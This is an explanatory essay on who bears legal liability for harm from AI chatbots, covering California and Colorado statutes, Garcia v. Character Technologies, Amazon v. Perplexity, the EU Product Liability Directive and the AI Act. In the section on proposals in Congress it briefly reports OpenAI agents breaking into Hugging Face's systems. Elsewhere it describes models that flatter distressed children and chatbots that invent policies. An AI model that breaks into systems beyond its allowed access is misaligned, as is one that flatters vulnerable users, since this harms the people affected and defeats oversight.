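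AB 316 may have little practical effect. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, and claimants must still prove every part of their case. The law stops both developers and deployers from blaming the software, but each can still argue that the other is responsible.

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), comes closer to holding the deployer responsible. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. The law places duties on the "operator", the person who makes the chatbot platform available to users in the state, regardless of who trained the model. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if they might reasonably think otherwise. It also cannot let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content that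 encourages suicide or self-harm. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 does not cover Tarn Air's chatbot, because the law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. It would probably apply to a toy company whose talking bear befriends a child, even if the company had rented the model and bought the rest from a vendor.

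In September 2026 the governor signed a further law on children's use of these chatbots. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators, from July 2027, to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to take measures that reasonably reduce those risks. It also lets children sue over actual harm from certain violations. The new law deletes SB 243's duties towards users the operator knows are minors. California laws usually take effect on January 1, so the old protections may end six months before most of the new ones begin.

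### Which person acted

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, took up a related question in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the appeals court cancelled that order.

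The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person, including a company, and that the assistant is a tool, so either Perplexity or the user must have accessed Amazon's computers. When a user gave the assistant a task, it sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and received instructions for navigating the site. But only the browser on the user's computer exchanged data with Amazon. On those facts, the court held that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

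The ruling supports the case against deployers on only one point, that the software can't be the responsible party. The court attributed the access to the user, even though Perplexity offered the assistant under its own name, profited from it and sent it instructions.

The reasons for that result are fairly specific to hacking law. The Act is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals. They were also deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a claim for injury or loss. They also expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to count as accessing Amazon's computers itself.

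The design of a business chatbot could well lead to a different answer. Suppose that Tarn Air's chatbot books hotel rooms for stranded passengers by connecting to the hotel's reservation system. The request would come from a server belonging to the airline or its vendor, not from the passenger's phone. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that an agent that communicates directly with another company's servers may get a different result. A court would then have to choose between the airline, which set the chatbot its task, the vendor, whose server made the connection, and perhaps the developer, whose model picked the step. The Ninth Circuit gave no test for choosing between them.

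### What a small deployer can do

Critics object that this view puts the burden on a company that may understand the technology least. A clinic with ten employees can't inspect a language model's parameters, and couldn't repair them if it found a fault. Supporters usually reply that the clinic doesn't need to, because it can test the chatbot, limit its topics, pass difficult questions to staff, or decide not to have one.

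The computing for 1,000 test conversations would cost $55 at the 5.5 cents per conversation worked out for Tarn Air. Most of the expense would be the time staff spend reading them. Rarer faults take more tests to find. If a chatbot goes wrong in one conversation in 100, about 300 random tests give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If it goes wrong in one in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 tests, and reading those at a minute each would take 500 hours, which is more than any small business will spend.

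A deployer can test its chatbot much more effectively by choosing the questions, because it knows which of its policies changed recently and which mistakes would be expensive. Air Canada could have asked its chatbot whether a passenger may claim a bereavement fare after the trip, and compared the reply with its webpage. A deployer would need to repeat such tests whenever its supplier replaces the model, so DLA Piper recommends continued monitoring and auditing as well as testing.

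Narrowing the chatbot's task helps with errors that testing misses. Aesthetify could have listed its doctors' qualifications in fixed text on a web page and told the chatbot to refer all questions about those qualifications to that page. A model may ignore such an instruction, so it would be safer to filter out these questions before they reach the model. Southwest similarly sends booking changes to its website.

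California will soon require some companies to help customers reach staff on request. *AB 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor signed in September 2026, applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a human during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Only public prosecutors can enforce this, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. But the duty applies only if the customer asks, and Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer. Moffatt did speak to an employee that day, but did not learn that the answer was wrong.

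California's lawmakers seem to accept part of the objection about small companies. AB 1609 doesn't apply to them. The American Innovators Network argued that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final version of SB 1119 exempts operators with less than $500 million in revenue from its independent audits until 2032, but they must still assess and reduce the risks to children.

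The reply to the critics is strongest when the chatbot makes a false statement about the deployer's own business. The airline knows its refund rules and the clinic knows its doctors' qualifications, so each can recognise a wrong answer without understanding machine learning. The reply is weaker for the maker of the talking bear. A child may confide in the bear for months, and the company has no list of correct replies to check the model's output against. It can shorten the conversations and add a crisis protocol, but if the model tends to agree with whatever a distressed child says, the company can't retrain it. It could withdraw the toy, but if every small company did the same, the remaining suppliers would mostly be those large enough to train their own models.

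## The case for holding the model developer responsible

Unlike the toy company, the developer of the bear's model could change how the model responds to a distressed child. People who want to hold developers responsible argue that the company able to correct a fault at its source should pay for the harm the fault causes. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) urges American courts to take this approach.

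A fault in a model also reaches every product built on it. If Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers each spent $5,000 finding and working around the same fault, they would spend $59.5 million in total. The developer could perhaps fix it once for much less. Economists call the party that could prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider. Supporters think the developer is usually the least-cost avoider for faults in the model.

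They add that developers can afford to pay. A $2 million judgment could close a ten-person clinic, but Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in nine months. This argument is weaker for small, frequent errors such as mistaken refunds, since Anthropic receives only about 4.6 cents for a Tarn Air conversation.

### How product liability works

Supporters of holding the developer responsible mostly want to extend product liability, the law on injuries caused by defective goods, to AI. If one teddy bear leaves the factory with a loose eye, it has a manufacturing defect, but if every bear has eyes that a toddler can pull off, the design is defective. A tendency that a language model picked up in training is more like a design defect, because every copy of the model has it.

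An injured person who sues for negligence must show that the company was careless. Strict liability instead requires them to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and taking care is no defense for the company. If the developer ran every sensible test and still missed the model's tendency to agree with distressed children, a negligence claim would probably fail, but a strict liability claim might succeed.

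The difference is often smaller for design defects, because many American courts use a test that is almost the same as asking whether the designer took reasonable care. They call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, and they weigh the alternative's cost against the harm it would have prevented. A daily time limit on the bear would cost little and might prevent serious harm, so a bear without one could be defective.

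A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger. The claimant must show that a warning would have made a difference, so a buyer who never read the label may lose. When another company deploys the model, it is unclear whom the developer has to warn. The developer can describe the risk in technical documents for the toy company, but the child's parents are unlikely to read them.

Product liability law has specific rules for component makers. If a supplier sells a carmaker badly designed brakes, both may have to pay for a crash the brakes cause. If the brakes are sound but the carmaker fits them to a truck that is too heavy for them, the supplier normally pays nothing, unless it was substantially involved in fitting them and the fitting made the truck defective. A developer whose model runs inside another company's chatbot would be in roughly the same position as the brake supplier.

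### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, which the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida issued on May 21, 2025. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and other roles. He died by suicide ten months later, in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

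The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. The court dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let all her other claims against these defendants proceed. At that stage a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the court made no finding about what the app did to Sewell.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. If the court had agreed, the product liability claims would have failed. Florida's courts have no fixed definition of a product. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and one had rejected a claim over a video game alleged to have inspired a stabbing. But a Florida trial court had held that Lyft's app was a product in a case alleging that the app's design distracted a driver.

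The judge drew the same distinction in Garcia's complaint. Some parts concerned what the characters had told Sewell about sex and suicide, while others concerned the app's design. The app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had its characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge treated the app as a product for claims arising from such defects, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

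The line between design and words is hard to draw for a language model. A character that stutters to seem nervous does so only in words, yet the judge treated the mannerisms as design. On that reasoning, a model's general tendency to agree with children might also count as design, even if no single sentence it produced would.

The judge also accepted that the companies could owe users a duty of care. A duty to prevent suicide usually depends on having custody of the person, and Garcia conceded that nobody at the companies had custody of her son. But under Florida law, a company that creates a foreseeable risk of harming others must take precautions if it can control that risk. The judge found that releasing the app, as Garcia described it, met that test.

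#### How the claim reached Google

Garcia alleged that Google, which did not run the app, invented and first built the model underlying it. Character Technologies' founders had worked on language models at Google before they left in 2021. The judge held that Google would not be responsible if the founders had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and supplied the specialised computing without which the app "wouldn't be a product". If true, these allegations could make Google a component maker that took a substantial part in building the model into the app.

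In a separate claim, Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. She pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models. The judge contrasted Google's tailored services with those in an earlier Supreme Court case about Twitter, where the Islamic State had used the same features as everyone else.

Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied having made the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer called the ruling on component parts historic.

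No court tested either account, because Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, according to a CNN story cited in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The settlement left open whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, whether Google had supplied a component and whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, and Disney has since opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. The bankruptcy weakens the argument that developers can afford to pay, because Character Technologies had developed its own model. It also shows why claimants try to hold larger companies further up the chain liable.

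#### What it means for a rented model

Character Technologies was both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over another teenager's suicide. So neither case required a court to decide whether responsibility lies with a deployer, such as a toy company, or with the separate company that supplies its model. The claim against Google comes closest to raising that question.

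A family suing over the talking bear would find it easier than Garcia to show that the developer supplied a component, because the toy company pays for the model. It would be harder to show that the developer took part in building the bear, because thousands of businesses buy access on the same terms. Without that evidence, the family would have to prove that the model itself was defective. A developer that helps a toy company make the model safer for children may therefore increase its own legal risk, because it is also taking part in the design.

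### The EU's new rules

EU legislation has settled some of the questions *Garcia* left open. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lists software among the products for which manufacturers are strictly liable. It covers products that first reach the EU market, or first come into use there, after December 8, 2026 (the original text said December 9, before a correction in May 2026).

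The explanatory recitals of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) count software as a product, whether customers keep it on a device or use it over the internet, and count developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A component can be intangible, so a model that a chatbot calls over an API should qualify as one.

Older chatbots stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. A software update can be a substantial modification if the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee the change and the change alters or increases the danger. When Salesforce moves an airline's requests to a newer model, a court might have to decide whether that is a substantial modification.

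#### Which countries have adopted it

The Directive needs national legislation, because an EU directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished legislating. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

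Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to an October coalition statement, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German rules apply from December 9 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden will probably be late, because the law a committee there backed would start on January 1, 2027, with a vote planned for November 25 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive by December 9 (CMS, *Transposition Time Updates*).

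Countries mostly cannot make the rules stricter or looser, but they have some choices, including whether to allow one particular defence. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could be valuable to developers, whose models often behave in ways that no one predicted. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it for most products.

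#### Which losses count

The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover losses that are purely financial. Applied to chatbots, that gives these results:

| What happens | Type of loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn Air's chatbot misstates the refund rule and a passenger loses $300 | Purely financial | No |
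| An intruder uses a support chatbot to read someone's private messages | Privacy | No |
| The intruder also deletes family photos that have no backup | Destroyed personal data | Yes, if recovering or replacing them costs money and a defect caused the loss |
| A chatbot corrupts a clinic's business records | Data used professionally | No |
| A child needs treatment for depression after months of talking to the bear | Medically recognised psychological injury | Yes, if a defect in the bear caused it |

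The refund claim in Moffatt, the most famous chatbot case, would fail under the Directive whoever the passenger sued, even if the model were clearly at fault. The passenger would have to rely on contract, misrepresentation or consumer law, which the Directive does not change and which mainly make the airline liable. So the Directive would not help Moffatt, although it is the best-known legal change in favour of developer liability.

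Even without that exclusion, the airline and its suppliers could argue that the passenger was complaining about information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing a wrong health tip was not a defective product.

#### An injured child's claim

Suppose a doctor in Germany diagnoses depression in a child who talked to the bear every night, and the family thinks the bear's replies caused it. For the manufacturer to be liable, the bear must first be defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A court would consider children's needs and foreseeable behaviour, so a warning on the box telling children not to discuss their feelings would not be enough. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for that behaviour.

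The family could sue the toy company, which counts as the manufacturer because it put its name on the bear, even if a vendor built the software. They could also sue the model developer if the model was defective and made the bear defective. If the developer is American, the family could also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

Once the family has made its claim plausible, the court can order each defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and chat logs. It may require the company to compile material into a form the family can understand. If a defendant refuses, the court presumes the product defective. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, without explaining how the AI system works inside. The defendants can rebut each presumption.

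These presumptions worry businesses. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them, and participants at a March 2026 meeting in Brussels warned that inconsistent national laws could increase litigation. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to invoke in those countries.

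If more than one company is liable, the family can recover the whole sum from any of them. If the court awards €200,000 and the toy company has only €20,000 left, the family can collect all €200,000 from the developer, which may then try to get a share back from the toy company. Neither company can limit by contract what it owes the family, but contracts between the companies can affect who bears the loss in the end.

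The defendants could also argue that the bear hurt the child only through its words, and that words are information. The same difficulty arose in *Garcia*. The Directive counts software as a product but excludes the content of digital files, and a model's replies are content that the software composes as it runs. EU courts will have to decide whether to treat those replies as part of the software or as excluded content. The Directive expressly covers psychological injury and AI systems, which favours the family, since a chatbot can rarely injure a child's mind except by what it says.

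### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. It wants Congress to require both developers and deployers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors (a "duty of care"), and to make companies publish the results of safety evaluations.

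Senators have focused on other dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the rule "if you break it, you pay for it" for developers, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). He also wants developers to face product liability standards, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). In 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court.

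The newer bill, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It could apply to Tarn Air if its booking agent broke into a hotel's systems, but it would not help a passenger given a wrong answer about a refund or a child harmed by a toy.

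Another group of senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). As the title suggests, the plan concerned catastrophes, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary business chatbot.

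Any of these bills may struggle to pass. Hawley's position conflicts with that of much of the Republican party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Meanwhile, claimants are using existing law. Liu reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing, and that OpenAI called the suit meritless. Blycha, Myint and colleagues note in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that California itself sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards.

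### Objections and replies

#### A model has countless uses

One developer may supply an airline, a law firm and a toy company at once, and it can't foresee everything these customers or their users will do. OpenAI makes a related argument in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

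The rules for component makers already allow for much of this. Under the Directive, a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. The developer would therefore have a good defence if the toy company's system prompt told the model to agree with everything the child said, but a poor one if the model did so under a neutral prompt, especially if other customers had reported the problem.

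Many cases will fall between these two. The prompt might tell the model to be the child's best friend, and the model's own tendency to flatter might also contribute to the harm. A court could then hold both companies liable, but to divide the cost it would have to know how the model behaves without the prompt. The developer could test this fairly easily if it still had the same version of the model and could get the prompt and chat logs from the toy company or its vendor.

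#### The output may be protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak, and this limits lawsuits over speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, notes that the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades, and calls the Florida court's analysis cursory. If courts let people sue whenever a chatbot's words contribute to harm, developers might make their models refuse to discuss suicide, drugs or war, even with people who need help or are writing novels.

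The judge in *Garcia* accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The companies had compared their characters to those in video games, which are protected, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. The order cites Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked in an earlier case whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

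This reasoning doesn't settle whether a chatbot's output is speech. Developers choose how their models respond, through training and written rules, and a reader can learn from a text whether a person or a model wrote it. But even if the output is speech, a claim that an app failed to check ages doesn't depend on what any character said. The First Amendment defence is also weak for most business chatbots, because the amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements, such as an airline misstating its refund rules to customers.

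#### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue Facebook over a user's defamatory post. A developer might claim the same protection by arguing that its model only rearranges text that other people wrote.

Section 230 does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A model that invents a refund rule has produced text that nobody else supplied, unlike a search engine that displays a hotel's page. A chatbot that quotes a hotel review word for word is closer to the search engine, so the defence may work for some replies and fail for others in the same conversation. The *Garcia* order did not discuss Section 230, and much of this argument would again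 not apply to a claim about missing age checks.

#### Liability may reduce supply

Developers facing large, unpredictable claims might raise prices, withdraw from risky markets or release fewer models. Liu reports that senators at the September hearing disagreed over whether slowing AI development would let China take the lead. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability for deployers would similarly impede the use of AI agents if companies had no practical way to manage the risk, such as insurance.

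Supporters reply that other industries have coped with liability. European lawmakers had the same dispute in October 2026, over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. The comparison is fair for a toy that injures children, but it fits less well when a model is useful to millions of people and its faults are hard to separate from its abilities. A model's willingness to discuss painful subjects, for example, can help one user and harm another.

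If no developer can make a model safe for a child to confide in, supporters of developer liability may want developers to refuse to supply toy companies. But a toy company could then use an open-weight model. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, though a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is still liable for the software's defects. It is unclear whether a large company's free release of a model qualifies for the exemption. If it does, an injured child's family could sue only the toy company.

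## The case for duties that follow each party's role

A deployer and a model developer can each prevent faults that the other cannot. On a third view, each company should have duties that match what it knows and controls, so that neither has to answer for everything.

BSA, a trade body whose members include Microsoft and Salesforce, set out the software industry's version of this view in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* in June 2026. Like Reed and colleagues, it argues that developers know their models while deployers know how their business uses them. It adds "integrators", companies such as chatbot vendors that build a model into a product and know what they changed. BSA concludes that a duty placed on the wrong company is unworkable and protects consumers less. Its precedent is privacy law, which distinguishes the company that decides how and why to use personal data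 from the company that handles the data on its behalf.

BSA's members would benefit from a rule that ends a supplier's duties where its control ends, but the claim about knowledge is plausible. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Knowing the model did not enable Anthropic to predict what a new group of users would get it to do.

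If duties depend on knowledge, though, a company can reduce its duties by not looking. A vendor that never reads its chat logs won't find out that its search tool keeps returning old policies. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, avoids this problem. Under this guidance, each organisation should take on the tasks for which it has the information or capability, or the opportunity to develop that capability. By that standard, the vendor should read a sample of its logs because it easily could.

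### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is an attempt to write this view into law. A "provider" develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude, which can do many kinds of task. A chatbot built on Claude therefore has two providers, one for the model and one for the system around it. BSA compares the model to an engine and the system to the whole car.

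According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer has authority over a system if it decides what to use the system for and how, even without technical control. Tarn Air therefore doesn't stop being the deployer just because the vendor runs the software.

If the vendor sells Tarn Air a standard product built on Claude, the Act divides the main duties as follows:

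| Role in the AI Act | Company | Duty | Owed to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | Anthropic | Document the model's abilities and limits (Article 53) | The vendor | In force, but only from August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
| Provider of the model | Anthropic | Keep technical records and publish a summary of the training data (Article 53) | The EU's AI Office and the public | Same |
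| Provider of the system | Vendor | Design the chatbot to tell people that it is an AI (Article 50) | Everyone who talks to it | In force since August 2 |
| Provider of the system | Vendor | Mark generated content so that software can detect it (Article 50) | Anyone who later comes across the content | In force, since December 2 for older systems |
| Provider and deployer | Vendor and Tarn Air | Help staff to understand AI (Article 4) | Their own staff | In force, in a weakened form |
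| Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Nobody, unless Tarn Air changes the use | Risk management, human oversight and other safeguards | Regulators and the people affected | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The documents Anthropic owes the vendor must cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. Under Article 53, these documents go to companies that build systems on the model, so an airline that only deploys such a system has no claim to them. The later deadline for older models applies to GPT-4o, a 2024 model in Salesforce's default mix, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to meet these duties for it.

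The table has no row for a cloud reseller. When Amazon hosts Claude, Anthropic remains the model's provider because it developed Claude and sells it under its own name.

Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for describing a model and commits signatories to answer a downstream company's request for further information, normally within 14 days. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, whose providers must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires far more action against malicious misuse than the Act does. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports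 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code but Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign still has the legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models since August 2, 2026, according to the lawyers Massa, Grech and Scicluna. Much of the rest of the Act was due to start on the same day, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff, so companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and only have to support their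 learning, without guaranteeing any particular level.

A national authority supervises Tarn Air's chatbot system, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the model it runs on. If one company makes both, as Google does with its Gemini app, the AI Office generally supervises both.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

An airline passenger is most likely to notice the duty in Article 50, which requires the provider to design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. There is an exception when this is obvious, but the Commission limits it to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt. Helpdesk chatbots don't qualify, because customers may think a person is replying.

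A chatbot can open by saying that it is an AI, and one prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough. The Commission does not accept a line in the terms and conditions, a vague label such as "assistant", or a general statement that the website uses AI. It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as complaints handling, financial advice and conversations with children. The talking bear would need reminders that a child can understand.

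Agents have a further duty, so if Tarn Air's chatbot emails a hotel clerk to find rooms for stranded passengers, it must disclose that it is an AI acting for the airline. Article 50 does not apply when staff use an AI tool to draft a reply, then properly review and send it. It also excludes simple rule-based responders, so it would not have covered Air Canada's chatbot if that chatbot only served prewritten replies, as it may have done.

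A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A vendor with €2 billion in turnover could therefore pay up to €60 million, and a clinic that built its own chatbot and has €1 million in turnover could pay up to €30,000.

The notice may also weaken a passenger's claim, because a deployer could argue that a passenger who knew they were talking to an AI should not have relied on its answer. The German court that ruled against Google in June 2026 rejected a similar argument, and the Commission states in its guidelines that consumer law continues to apply alongside Article 50. But the guidelines are not binding, and courts elsewhere may give the notice more weight.

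### When a business becomes a provider

An airline that builds a chatbot on a developer's API and runs it under its own name is both the provider and the deployer of that system, so it owes both sets of duties. The same is true if it modifies another company's system, for instance by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name.

Tarn Air's position is less clear. It bought a finished product, but it put its own name on the chat window and rewrote part of the system prompt. The Commission treats the seller as the provider when customers can use the system without modifying it or adding components, but doesn't say whether a customer's own system prompt counts as a modification. Tarn Air and its vendor could each believe that the other has to provide the notice. They can agree by contract who provides it, but probably not whom the authority may fine.

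Article 25 sets stricter rules for high-risk systems. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose Tarn Air's personnel department starts using the refund chatbot to interview and rank applicants for cabin crew jobs. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the airline would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would need to document the system, manage its risks and have it assessed, even though it did not write the software.

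The Omnibus clarified that the original provider must give the airline enough technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and how it fails, and allow access for testing. A provider that doesn't can now be fined. But it owes the airline none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Most providers could add that sentence to their terms, so the airline may take on the duties without gaining any right to the information. The Omnibus also postponed Article 25, so none of this applies before December 2027.

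#### Changing the model itself

A company that fine-tunes a model could become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with all the duties in Article 53. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. Suppose a developer trained an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Tarn Air's vendor would cross the threshold if it fine-tuned the whole model on more than 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 50,000 old support chats of 1,000 tokens each would use 50 million tokens, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

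Developers often keep the original figure secret. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't find or estimate it should use a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model that poses systemic risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Under the lower figure, the vendor could train on about 79 billion tokens, still about 1,600 times as many as its chats contain.

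Hardly any company that adapts a chatbot will reach these thresholds, which spares small firms a lot of paperwork. But the thresholds are based on how much computing a company uses to train a model, and a little training can change a model's behaviour a lot. A toy company might fine-tune a model on a few thousand affectionate conversations to make its bear more lovable, and inadvertently make the bear more likely to agree with a distressed child. The toy company would be the provider of the bear's chatbot system, but the developer would remain the only provider of the fine-tuned model, even though it had not chosen the model's new behaviour.

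### Colorado and China

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed on May 14, 2026, divides duties between developers and deployers, but only for automated tools that influence important decisions about people. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect, so companies have no duties under either law in December 2026.

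Colorado's revised AI law will require the developer of a decision tool to give deployers technical documentation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* lists the deployer's duties, including notice before use, records kept for three years, a plain-language explanation and human review. A bank whose chatbot screens loan applicants, for example, would have to tell them so in advance and explain a refusal. Tarn Air's chatbot probably falls outside the law, since a refund is hardly the same kind of important decision.

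The 2024 law would have demanded more, including risk-management programmes and impact assessments. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Technology companies had warned that the earlier rules would drive business out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the replacement, called the old law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Colorado kept both roles but dropped the most demanding duty attached to them, which shows that a law can divide responsibilities clearly and still require very little of anyone.

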